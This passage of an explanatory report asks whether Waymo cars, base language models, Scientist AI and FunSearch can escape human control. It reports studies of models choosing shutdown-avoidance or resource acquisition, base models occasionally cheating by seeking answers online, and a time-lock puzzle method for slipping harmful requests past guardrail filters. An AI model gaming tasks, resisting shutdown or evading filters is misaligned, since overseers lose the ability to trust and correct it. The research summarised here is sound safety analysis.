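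That same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 affected vehicles to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The car had therefore been inside its domain as defined that morning, but would have been outside the revised one. People define these domains and can leave something out. The first revision was evidently not enough, because in May Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas over extreme weather and further trouble with flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported.

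### What the remote staff do

A Waymo car that can't interpret a scene can send a question to a remote worker. SAE defines this remote assistance as information or advice, so the car continues to do the driving. Waymo says the arrangement has helped it expand safely, and cites an outside audit that found its programme in line with industry practice.

Remote assistance slightly lowers the car's autonomy and gives the car access to human general knowledge when its own is not enough. The system the company operates includes people in an office several states away, though a passenger who sees an empty driver's seat may assume that a machine is doing everything. The remote staff can be wrong, as one of the school bus cases below shows.

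### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
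| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less common, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86 per cent less common. The figure for serious injuries implies about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Three is a small count, but a fleet with a true average of nine would rarely have so few, and even nine would be 84 per cent below the benchmark.

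The reduction varies greatly by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. The published totals do not separate rear-end crashes in which the Waymo was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also adjusted the human injury figures on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but made no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

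One criticism of comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, partly addresses this by using newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, as a second benchmark. Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those cars.

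Other criticisms concern the driving conditions. The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. The cities in it have no appreciable snow, and the researchers could not adjust for the time of day. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore apply to the conditions in which Waymo collected the data, and a fleet that moves to icy rural roads would have to establish its safety record again. Some trips also carry no passenger, so there are fewer people to injure, but this can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments.

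An independent study by IIHS is a useful check on these figures, which Waymo produced itself. IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The 68 per cent figure varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study supports Waymo's main claim, and its figure for injuries is almost the same as the company's. It also found that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

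### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below the human one. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths happen independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−rm). The operator needs enough miles that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

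e^(−rm) = 0.05

m = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's total was 271 million miles as of June 2026. Its cars were already covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so the total has almost certainly passed 275 million since.

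But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths that were someone else's fault. The same test requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. Showing that a fleet is five times as safe as human drivers would take nearly 1.4 billion miles even with no deaths.

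The human rate is also a poor match for a taxi fleet. It covers the whole country, including freeways and rural roads, and it divides deaths by the miles of all traffic. In Waymo's example of the second problem, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Traffic as a whole has had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Comparing all fatal crashes involving an operator's cars with a traffic-wide rate therefore makes the cars look worse than they are. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars prevent serious injuries in its cities, but the company does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles there for a statistically significant result.

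### Three failures

#### Cruise and the injured pedestrian, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, for which the correct response was to pull over. The car then moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

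Cruise had designed the car to drive in San Francisco at night, so it was operating inside its domain. Few human drivers could have avoided the first impact. The dragging was the car's own failure, caused by its fallback of pulling out of traffic. That is usually the safer way to end a trip, but here the car needed to detect that a person was underneath it.

Cruise then failed to tell the authorities plainly what happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the company had not shown it the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in November 2024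 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and a California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as having lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

These human failures matter for any safety claim about a car. Regulators rely on the operator for video and crash reports, so a company that hides a fault can keep dangerous software on the road, whatever the software's other properties.

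#### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Georgia stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, later asked Waymo about 19 documented violations in Austin, Texas.

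NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release from August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the path when it should have stayed put. The new predictions upset the balance between two sensible aims, much as the changed probability did in the example of the cyclist.

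Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles in November and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it considered the fix sufficient and would not suspend service, though Texas authorities had asked it to. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it.

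At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

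All of this happened inside the domain. The morning in Austin was clear and dry, and school buses are a routine part of city traffic. Waymo reported no collisions from the software fault, so the crash statistics above don't reflect these repeated violations of an important rule, even though each one put children at some risk.

#### Waymo and freeway construction, 2026

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and paused them the following May after several cars drove on sections closed for construction (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). According to the company's July filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began restoring freeway trips at the end of July.

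In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that it also took its cars off freeways in every other market. Within days Waymo issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives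 the number of vehicles as 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

The freeway was inside the domain, but no car should enter a closed lane, and the cars did so because they failed to recognise the boundary. Relying on a domain for safety has this weakness in general. The software can exactly enforce limits that are fixed on a map, such as the edge of a city. But when a new limit appears overnight as a row of cones, the car can respect it only if its perception and planning work. Those are the same parts of the system that the domain is supposed to protect from conditions they can't handle.

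### Whether low generality prevents loss of control

None of these failures was a loss of control in the sense used here, and Waymo's actions are good evidence of that. It changed the operating limits of 3,791 cars in a day, stopped service in four cities and withdrew from freeways nationwide, and no car interfered with these changes. The cars are capable and goal-directed, so weakness or a lack of agency can't explain why they stayed under control, as it can for a lawn mower or AlphaFold.

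A driverless car comes closer to escaping human control than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero has no input that represents a person trying to stop it, whereas a driverless car can detect a police officer's raised hand, has an objective that favours moving, and is able to keep going. When a Waymo drives past an officer who is signalling it to stop, the officer briefly loses control of it, probably because the software misread the gesture or gave it too little weight. The planner only compares possible paths a short way ahead, so it cannot represent officers as a recurring obstacle or consider that the company might withdraw the car next week. To act on such information, it would need to know about companies and regulators and have some means of influencing them.

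Low generality does therefore protect against loss of control, but so does the cars' dependence on the company. They need Waymo for charging, repairs and software, and Waymo can recall them to a depot. A narrow system without those ties, such as a solar-powered drone with no radio link, could be much harder to stop. The judgement in the Singapore document is sound for a taxi fleet that a company supervises closely, but it leaves out how much that supervision contributes to keeping the cars under control.

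"Narrow" is also a matter of degree, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Waymo as more general than AlphaGo. To drive well in a city, a car has to read temporary signs, distinguish a parked bus from one that is letting children off, predict whether a pedestrian is about to step out, and interpret a police officer's gestures. Several of the failures above happened because the car couldn't interpret its surroundings well enough. A developer might reasonably respond by adding a model with broader knowledge of the world. That could prevent accidents, but each addition would weaken the argument that the car is safe because its knowledge is limited to driving.

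A driverless car's narrowness limits the kinds of harm it can cause, but not how severe a crash can be. It can't design a toxin or defraud a pensioner, but a two-tonne car can kill a person it hits. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries, but could have died if the car had been going faster.

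The strongest objection to treating these risks as small and local is that every car in the fleet runs nearly the same software. A human driver's bad habit makes one car more dangerous, but a software fault can affect the whole fleet. When Waymo released its faulty update in 2025, NHTSA's recall report put the share of affected vehicles at 100 per cent. The fault spread across the fleet in mid-September and remained in some cars until 17 November. A fault that appeared only in rare conditions, such as the first heavy snow in a new city, could cause many crashes on one day, and a good average over past miles would have given little warning. Shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars in less than two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

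Hackers can exploit the same connection. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on a highway with a human driver at the wheel, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An intruder who could send software to a driverless fleet might direct thousands of vehicles at once, and even a false answer from someone posing as a remote worker could send a car past a stopped school bus. Either attack would be misuse, because a person supplies the goal, but the operator would still have lost control of its cars. Remote stopping and updating make a fleet easier for its operator to control but also a more valuable target, so any safety claim about the cars should cover the security of that connection.

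## Base language models: broad ability without a trained goal

AlphaZero, Cicero and Waymo's cars each pursue goals in one domain. A base language model is nearly the opposite. It can continue almost any kind of text, but its training never rewarded it for achieving anything with that text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces the base model. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT.

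AlphaFold supports the claim that a system without agency will not escape human control, but AlphaFold is also narrow. A base model is broad, so it is a better test of how much protection a lack of agency gives by itself.

### How pretraining works

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a document, training compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the one that actually occurred and calculates a penalty, the loss:

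loss = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She put the kettle on and made a cup of tea." If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Training adjusts the weights so that "tea" becomes more likely in similar sentences. If its probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The losses for all the tokens in a document add up to −log of the probability the model gave to the whole document.

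The formula also penalises false confidence. Suppose that half of all writers would end that sentence with "tea" and half with "coffee". A model that gives each word 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, for an average of 1.20. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word occurs, even if no single word is the most likely.

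A language model needs a lot of knowledge to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page with the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. Predicting the rest requires a method for multiplying large numbers. A model also needs the rules of chess to predict the moves in a recorded game.

When a model generates text, ordinary software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering it to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 into 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

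### One model, many kinds of text

The prompt determines what a base model writes. After "Cream the butter and sugar until pale, then", a likely continuation adds the eggs. After "Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b have no common factor. Then", a likely continuation is "a² = 2b², so a is even". After "The Baron locked the door and smiled. 'You should have left", it is probably a threat. The same weights produce all three continuations without an instruction to switch from recipes to mathematics or fiction.

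A base model is also not trained to fulfil requests. Even post-trained models can continue a request as text instead of fulfilling it when the prompt lacks chat formatting. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text "Please write me a poem about cats", and it continued with the technical data found at the end of a programming file, as if the request were a line in that file.

OpenAI's GPT-3 made the breadth of such models widely known in 2020. Earlier language models had usually needed extra training for each task. GPT-3's researchers instead put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, followed by a new question, and let the model continue the pattern. They called this few-shot learning, although the model's weights did not change. With this method, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80 per cent of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. It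 also correctly answered 71 per cent of the questions in a trivia benchmark.

Base models can now do much harder work. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. They solved between 4 and 39 per cent at the first attempt, depending on the model and the software around it. On a benchmark of research questions that require searching through documents, they scored between 15 and 29 per cent. Leading companies keep their strongest base models private, so these figures probably understate what the best base models can do.

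### The case that a base model is not an agent

AlphaZero was trained to win, and each of its moves changed the board it saw next. A language model in pretraining is trained to predict existing text, and its predictions don't change what it sees next. If it gives "coffee" a high probability but the next word in the novel is "tea", it still predicts the following word from the text with "tea" in it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model in pretraining never encounters the consequences of its outputs, so it has no incentive to model them. It also can't lower its loss by steering towards text that is easier to predict, because the text is already fixed.

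Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for signs that this changes in post-training. They measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. One of their tests used OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion weights and published versions from several stages of training. The base version was about as uncertain when reading its own text as when reading other models' text. After the first stage of post-training, the model became more certain when reading its own answers in a chat, and later stages, including reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect. Post-training therefore seems to teach a model to react differently to text it wrote itself, which an agent would need to do to follow through on its own earlier steps.

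They also gave a base model and its post-trained version eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. On every prompt, the post-trained model's answers were concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's. The base model's wider spread is what we would expect from the tea and coffee arithmetic. Further tests suggested that the post-trained model's topic was set before it wrote its first word.

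Marks and colleagues tested for preferences directly. In each of 50 prompts, a user offered two tasks, one that the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and one that it avoids, such as planning to poison a city's water. The user said a coin flip would decide between them, and the prompt stopped just before the result, so the model had to predict how the coin landed. In one example, the post-trained model gave a probability of 88 per cent to the side that led to its preferred task and 1 per cent to the other. Its base model typically gave each side around 50 per cent. This is good evidence that the base model lacks the assistant's preferences, but it doesn't rule out others, because a model with different preferences might also give each side around 50 per cent on these tasks.

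A base model has no memory between prompts. If one prompt leads it to write a character who wants to rob a bank, that aim doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

### The simulator account

Writers on AI safety used to sort imagined systems into three types, which Scott Alexander describes on his blog Astral Codex Ten. An agent pursues a goal without further instruction, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that GPT models are none of these. Janus called a GPT model a simulator, and called the characters it simulates in its text simulacra.

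janus's essay compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern a burglar and the guard who stops him without favouring either. Similarly, a base model can write a villain's scheme and then its collapse, because villains' schemes usually collapse in fiction. The villain has a goal in the sense that his lines make sense only as attempts to get something, but the model will produce whatever usually follows, including his death. janus concludes that a predictor can simulate characters with any goal, and that a character's goal reveals little about what the model was trained to do.

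Marks and colleagues call a similar position the "operating system" view. They contrast it with the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model has its own aims and acts out its characters. They are unsure which view fits post-trained models better, but they consider it extreme to think that a base model already has hidden aims.

The simulator account explains why one model can sound selfless in one document and murderous in the next. It is less reassuring about safety, because a simulated character's words can have real effects. If software runs a simulated hacker's commands, they do the same damage to the computer whether the goal belonged to the model or the character.

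### Base models at work as programmers

Qin and colleagues tested how well a base model could solve software problems by simulating a programmer. They left the model's weights unchanged and presented each problem as an unfinished log of a programmer at work. The log began with three steps taken by a post-trained model, such as listing the project's files. The base model then wrote the next thought and command, software ran the command and added the result to the log, and the cycle repeated for up to 30 steps. If the model submitted its work without changing any code, or got stuck repeating a command, the software gave it one short hint.

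They compared two of these models with their post-trained versions.

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Ran tests on the code | 86% | 97% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Made a valid change after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Submitted a finished solution | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |

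The comparison does not cleanly measure what post-training adds, because the post-trained models used standard software and the base models used the adapted log. The base models usually ran tests, as programmers in their training text do, but they were much weaker at adjusting after a failure and at finishing, which are closer to what agency means here. MiMo's base model was also inconsistent. It solved 59 per cent of the problems at least once in eight attempts, but only 16 per cent in all eight.

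The three opening steps helped the two base models, which solved 33 and 42 per cent of a sample of 100 problems with them, and 24 and 28 per cent without. The steps did not contain the solution, and the models did fairly well without them, so the post-trained model's example can't account for most of the result.

Qin and colleagues also checked 24,000 attempts for signs that the models had cheated by looking up answers online. The models tried to use the network in 0.6 per cent of attempts and appeared to be looking for a solution in 0.07 per cent. This low rate fits the earlier finding by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to game their tasks. However, the two studies used different tasks, and a weak model may cheat less because it fails to find a shortcut.

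### Goals and plans inside a predictor

Human writing is full of people who want things, so a model that predicts it well has to keep track of their goals. In a story that Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model helped write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only if his ambition affects what he does.

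Training on text prediction can also shape a model's predictions about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied what the text contained about AI. They prompted the models with "You are an AI assistant" and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, that would serve many goals.

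| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios based on articles | Misaligned choices, scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the misaligned action half the time, so 45 per cent is hardly evidence of a drive for self-preservation. The differences between the models are more informative. The added documents were about situations like those in the article scenarios, but the models given good examples also improved on the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents. Those models had evidently learned a general expectation of how an AI assistant behaves.

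The expectation partly persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. This shows that pretraining can influence which goals a simulated assistant has, even though the base model pursues none of its own. The results are multiple-choice answers from small models, so larger models that can take actions might behave differently.

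In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They counted a model as planning if it had an internal signal for a later word and if suppressing that signal both removed the word and changed the text leading up to it. In one programming task, the tuned model had a signal for the "2" in "(n+2)" before it wrote the formula's first bracket. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the model wrote a different program, which did not use the formula and failed.

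The base version also planned, but less effectively. It solved the tasks that needed no planning and did worse on those that did. Nainani and colleagues therefore concluded that tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The comparison favours the tuned version, because they chose only tasks it could solve. Planning to write a "2" later in a formula is also very different from planning to change something in the world. These results are stronger evidence that base models contain parts an agent could use than that they are agents.

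### Agent transcripts in the training text

Base models are becoming harder to distinguish from agents because developers now add records of agents at work to the pretraining text. Qin and colleagues tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. The second stage added questions, answers and examples of following instructions. The third added agent-like transcripts and increased the context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

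After the second stage, 97 per cent of the model's commands were valid, but it solved only 10 per cent of the software problems. After the third, it solved 27 per cent, changed and tested code more often, and got stuck in loops less often. The agent transcripts added in the third stage probably caused much of the improvement, but the longer reading window may have helped too, since a programmer's log soon grows past 8,000 tokens. The 10 per cent result shows that a model can do a little of this work before developers train it on any agent transcripts.

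*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar method for giving a base model agent-like behaviour before post-training. Models fine-tuned from that base consistently did better than models fine-tuned from an ordinary one. Ordinary web text is changing too, because people post chatbot conversations that developers later collect.

Base language models are trained to predict the next token, with loss −log p, so they get no reward for completing a task. But a model that accurately predicts an agent's next command will behave much like the agent when software runs its output. A developer who calls a model "only a base model" should therefore describe its training text as well as its loss.

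### How easily people can add agency

A base model by itself poses no more risk of loss of control than AlphaFold does. The model does nothing between prompts, and its training does not favour resisting its operators.

People can add agency to a base model far more easily than to AlphaFold. AlphaFold returns coordinates, which no computer can run as commands. A base model is general enough to return any text, including computer commands, emails and purchase orders, so a scaffold can turn its predictions into actions. Qin and colleagues did this with a log format, three example steps and a few hints, without changing any of the weights.

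A prompt alone can change a base model's behaviour considerably. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen helpful conversations before the user's question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same.

As with protein design tools, a base model's lack of agency does little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants a thousand fake reviews can paste in five real ones and let the model continue the list. Post-training often adds some protection. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for making anthrax, it changed the subject every time, even outside a chat. A base model has no training in refusal, so it may be less safe than the more agent-like assistant built from it. Criminals are limited mainly by how awkward a base model is to direct, but this matters little to a user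 who knows how to write a prompt.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would be broad and capable without being an agent. The paper identifies three properties of agents: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have the first, very little of the second and none of the third. It would only estimate probabilities, and people could use it to speed up research, check the actions of less trustworthy AI systems and help build more capable systems safely.

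*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI design in detail. Its main change to pretraining is in how it treats text. A base model learns what people write, so it is likely to continue an advertisement for a quack remedy with more praise. For Scientist AI, software would first rewrite "this remedy cures arthritis" as "the seller claimed that this remedy cures arthritis". The model would treat whether the remedy works as a separate unknown and estimate it from all the evidence, including who made the claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would enter the data as established facts. If the method works, a user who asks about the remedy gets a probability that it works instead of an imitation of the seller.

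The training must also not depend on the effects of the model's answers. Developers could not reward answers for pleasing users, or choose between versions of the model based on what happened after people used them. When the system is in use, separate software would withhold an answer if the model predicted that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

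P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping untrained, randomly initialised predictors by their loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The real values are unknown. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in training favours harm. The proof is only as reassuring as their arguments. They have also set out what rewriting the data must achieve, but have not yet given an algorithm that does it.

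*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) objects to using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It proves that some language models can receive harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to open. An attacker hides the request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open it, but the filter does not. A second proof shows that a filter checking the model's answers can fail to detect harmful ones even when it has more computing time than the model.

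The first proof would not apply to a guardrail as capable as the model it checks. But Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted model in that case. They add that some actions may be impossible to judge without carrying them out, which would require agency.

These proofs show that some models defeat every efficient filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct are contrived, but they answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their question about the untrusted model has a partial answer in the experiment by Qin and colleagues, where base models often had the knowledge to fix a program but did not finish fixing it. A guardrail might likewise understand an action well without being good at carrying out long tasks. If judging an action requires a trial, people can run the trial, as they do with new medicines.

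The 2026 paper avoids much of this dispute by limiting its guarantee to harmful aims that arise inside the predictor. The guarantee excludes adversarial prompts, honest mistakes, misuse of the predictor and the safety of agents that people build on top of it. Even if the guarantee holds, a user could ask an honest predictor which of several frauds is most likely to succeed, and then commit that one.

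## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models inside an evolutionary search

Qin and colleagues made a base model act by running the commands it wrote. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also run what a language model writes, but the model only suggests changes to a computer program. Ordinary software tests each new version and chooses which ones to develop further. Both systems have beaten long-standing records in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve has shortened the training of the language models it depends on.

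### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch is meant for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it is hard to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table, but checking a finished plan takes minutes.

A person supplies a starting program, which can be very poor, and an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions. The software stores the starting program with its score, then repeatedly picks good programs from the store, shows them to a language model and asks for a changed version. It runs each new version, and the evaluator scores it. The software adds versions that work to the store, and those with higher scores are more likely to appear in later prompts. The evaluator also protects the search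 from the language model's mistakes, because a program based on a wrong idea crashes or scores badly.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. If it developed only the best program so far, the store would soon fill with near copies of it, and the search would stall once no small change improved them. The islands all start from the same program, and each new program stays on its parents' island. Every four hours, the software ranks the islands by their best programs and deletes everything on the worse half. It restarts each of these with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives an unusual approach time to improve before it competes with the leaders, and keeps the search from spending forever on a failing one.

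Within an island, the software groups programs that have identical scores on every test. It picks group i with probability

exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

where s is a group's score, the sum covers all the groups on the island, and T is a temperature, which works much like the setting for a language model's choice of tokens. With two groups that score 480 and 490, the better one has a 73 per cent chance if T is 10 and an 88 per cent chance if T is 5. T falls as the island fills up and then returns to its starting value, so the search alternates between trying weaker programs and concentrating on strong ones. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs have a better chance.

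### One generation on the cap set problem

There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three of these lists form a line if, at every position, their digits are all the same or all different. For example, 00000000, 00000001 and 00000002 form a line. The card game Set uses the same rule with four positions. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only for lists of up to six digits, and for six digits it is 112. With eight digits, there are far too many collections to try them all.

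When FunSearch looks for cap sets, the language model writes only the function that gives each list its priority. The researchers wrote the fixed procedure that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The starting function gives every list the same priority. If the procedure then takes the lists in numerical order, it ends up with the 256 lists that contain only 0s and 1s.

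One generation has five steps:

1. The software picks an island at random and two programs from it.
2. It copies their priority functions into a prompt, labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and adds the first line of a version 2.
3. The language model continues the text by writing the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator ranks all 6,561 lists with the new function, runs the fixed procedure and counts the lists in the resulting cap set.
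5. If the program produced a valid set within the time and memory limits, the software stores it on the same island with its score. Otherwise it deletes the program.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any previously known. The priority that the winning function gives a list depends on whether the list has the same digit at matching distances from its two ends. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. The results in the paper took around a million samples from a language model that had not been trained on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe that model as a "source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

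A short program is also easier to learn from than a list of 512 entries. In a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and told the system to search only for symmetric solutions. This raised the proven minimum for the factor by which cap sets grow with each added position, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The proven maximum is 2.756, so a wide gap remains.

### What AlphaEvolve added

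Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the basic cycle and removed many of FunSearch's limits.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function of up to 20 lines, in Python | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Language models | Small ones, with no benefit from larger ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, with better results from better models |
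| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several |

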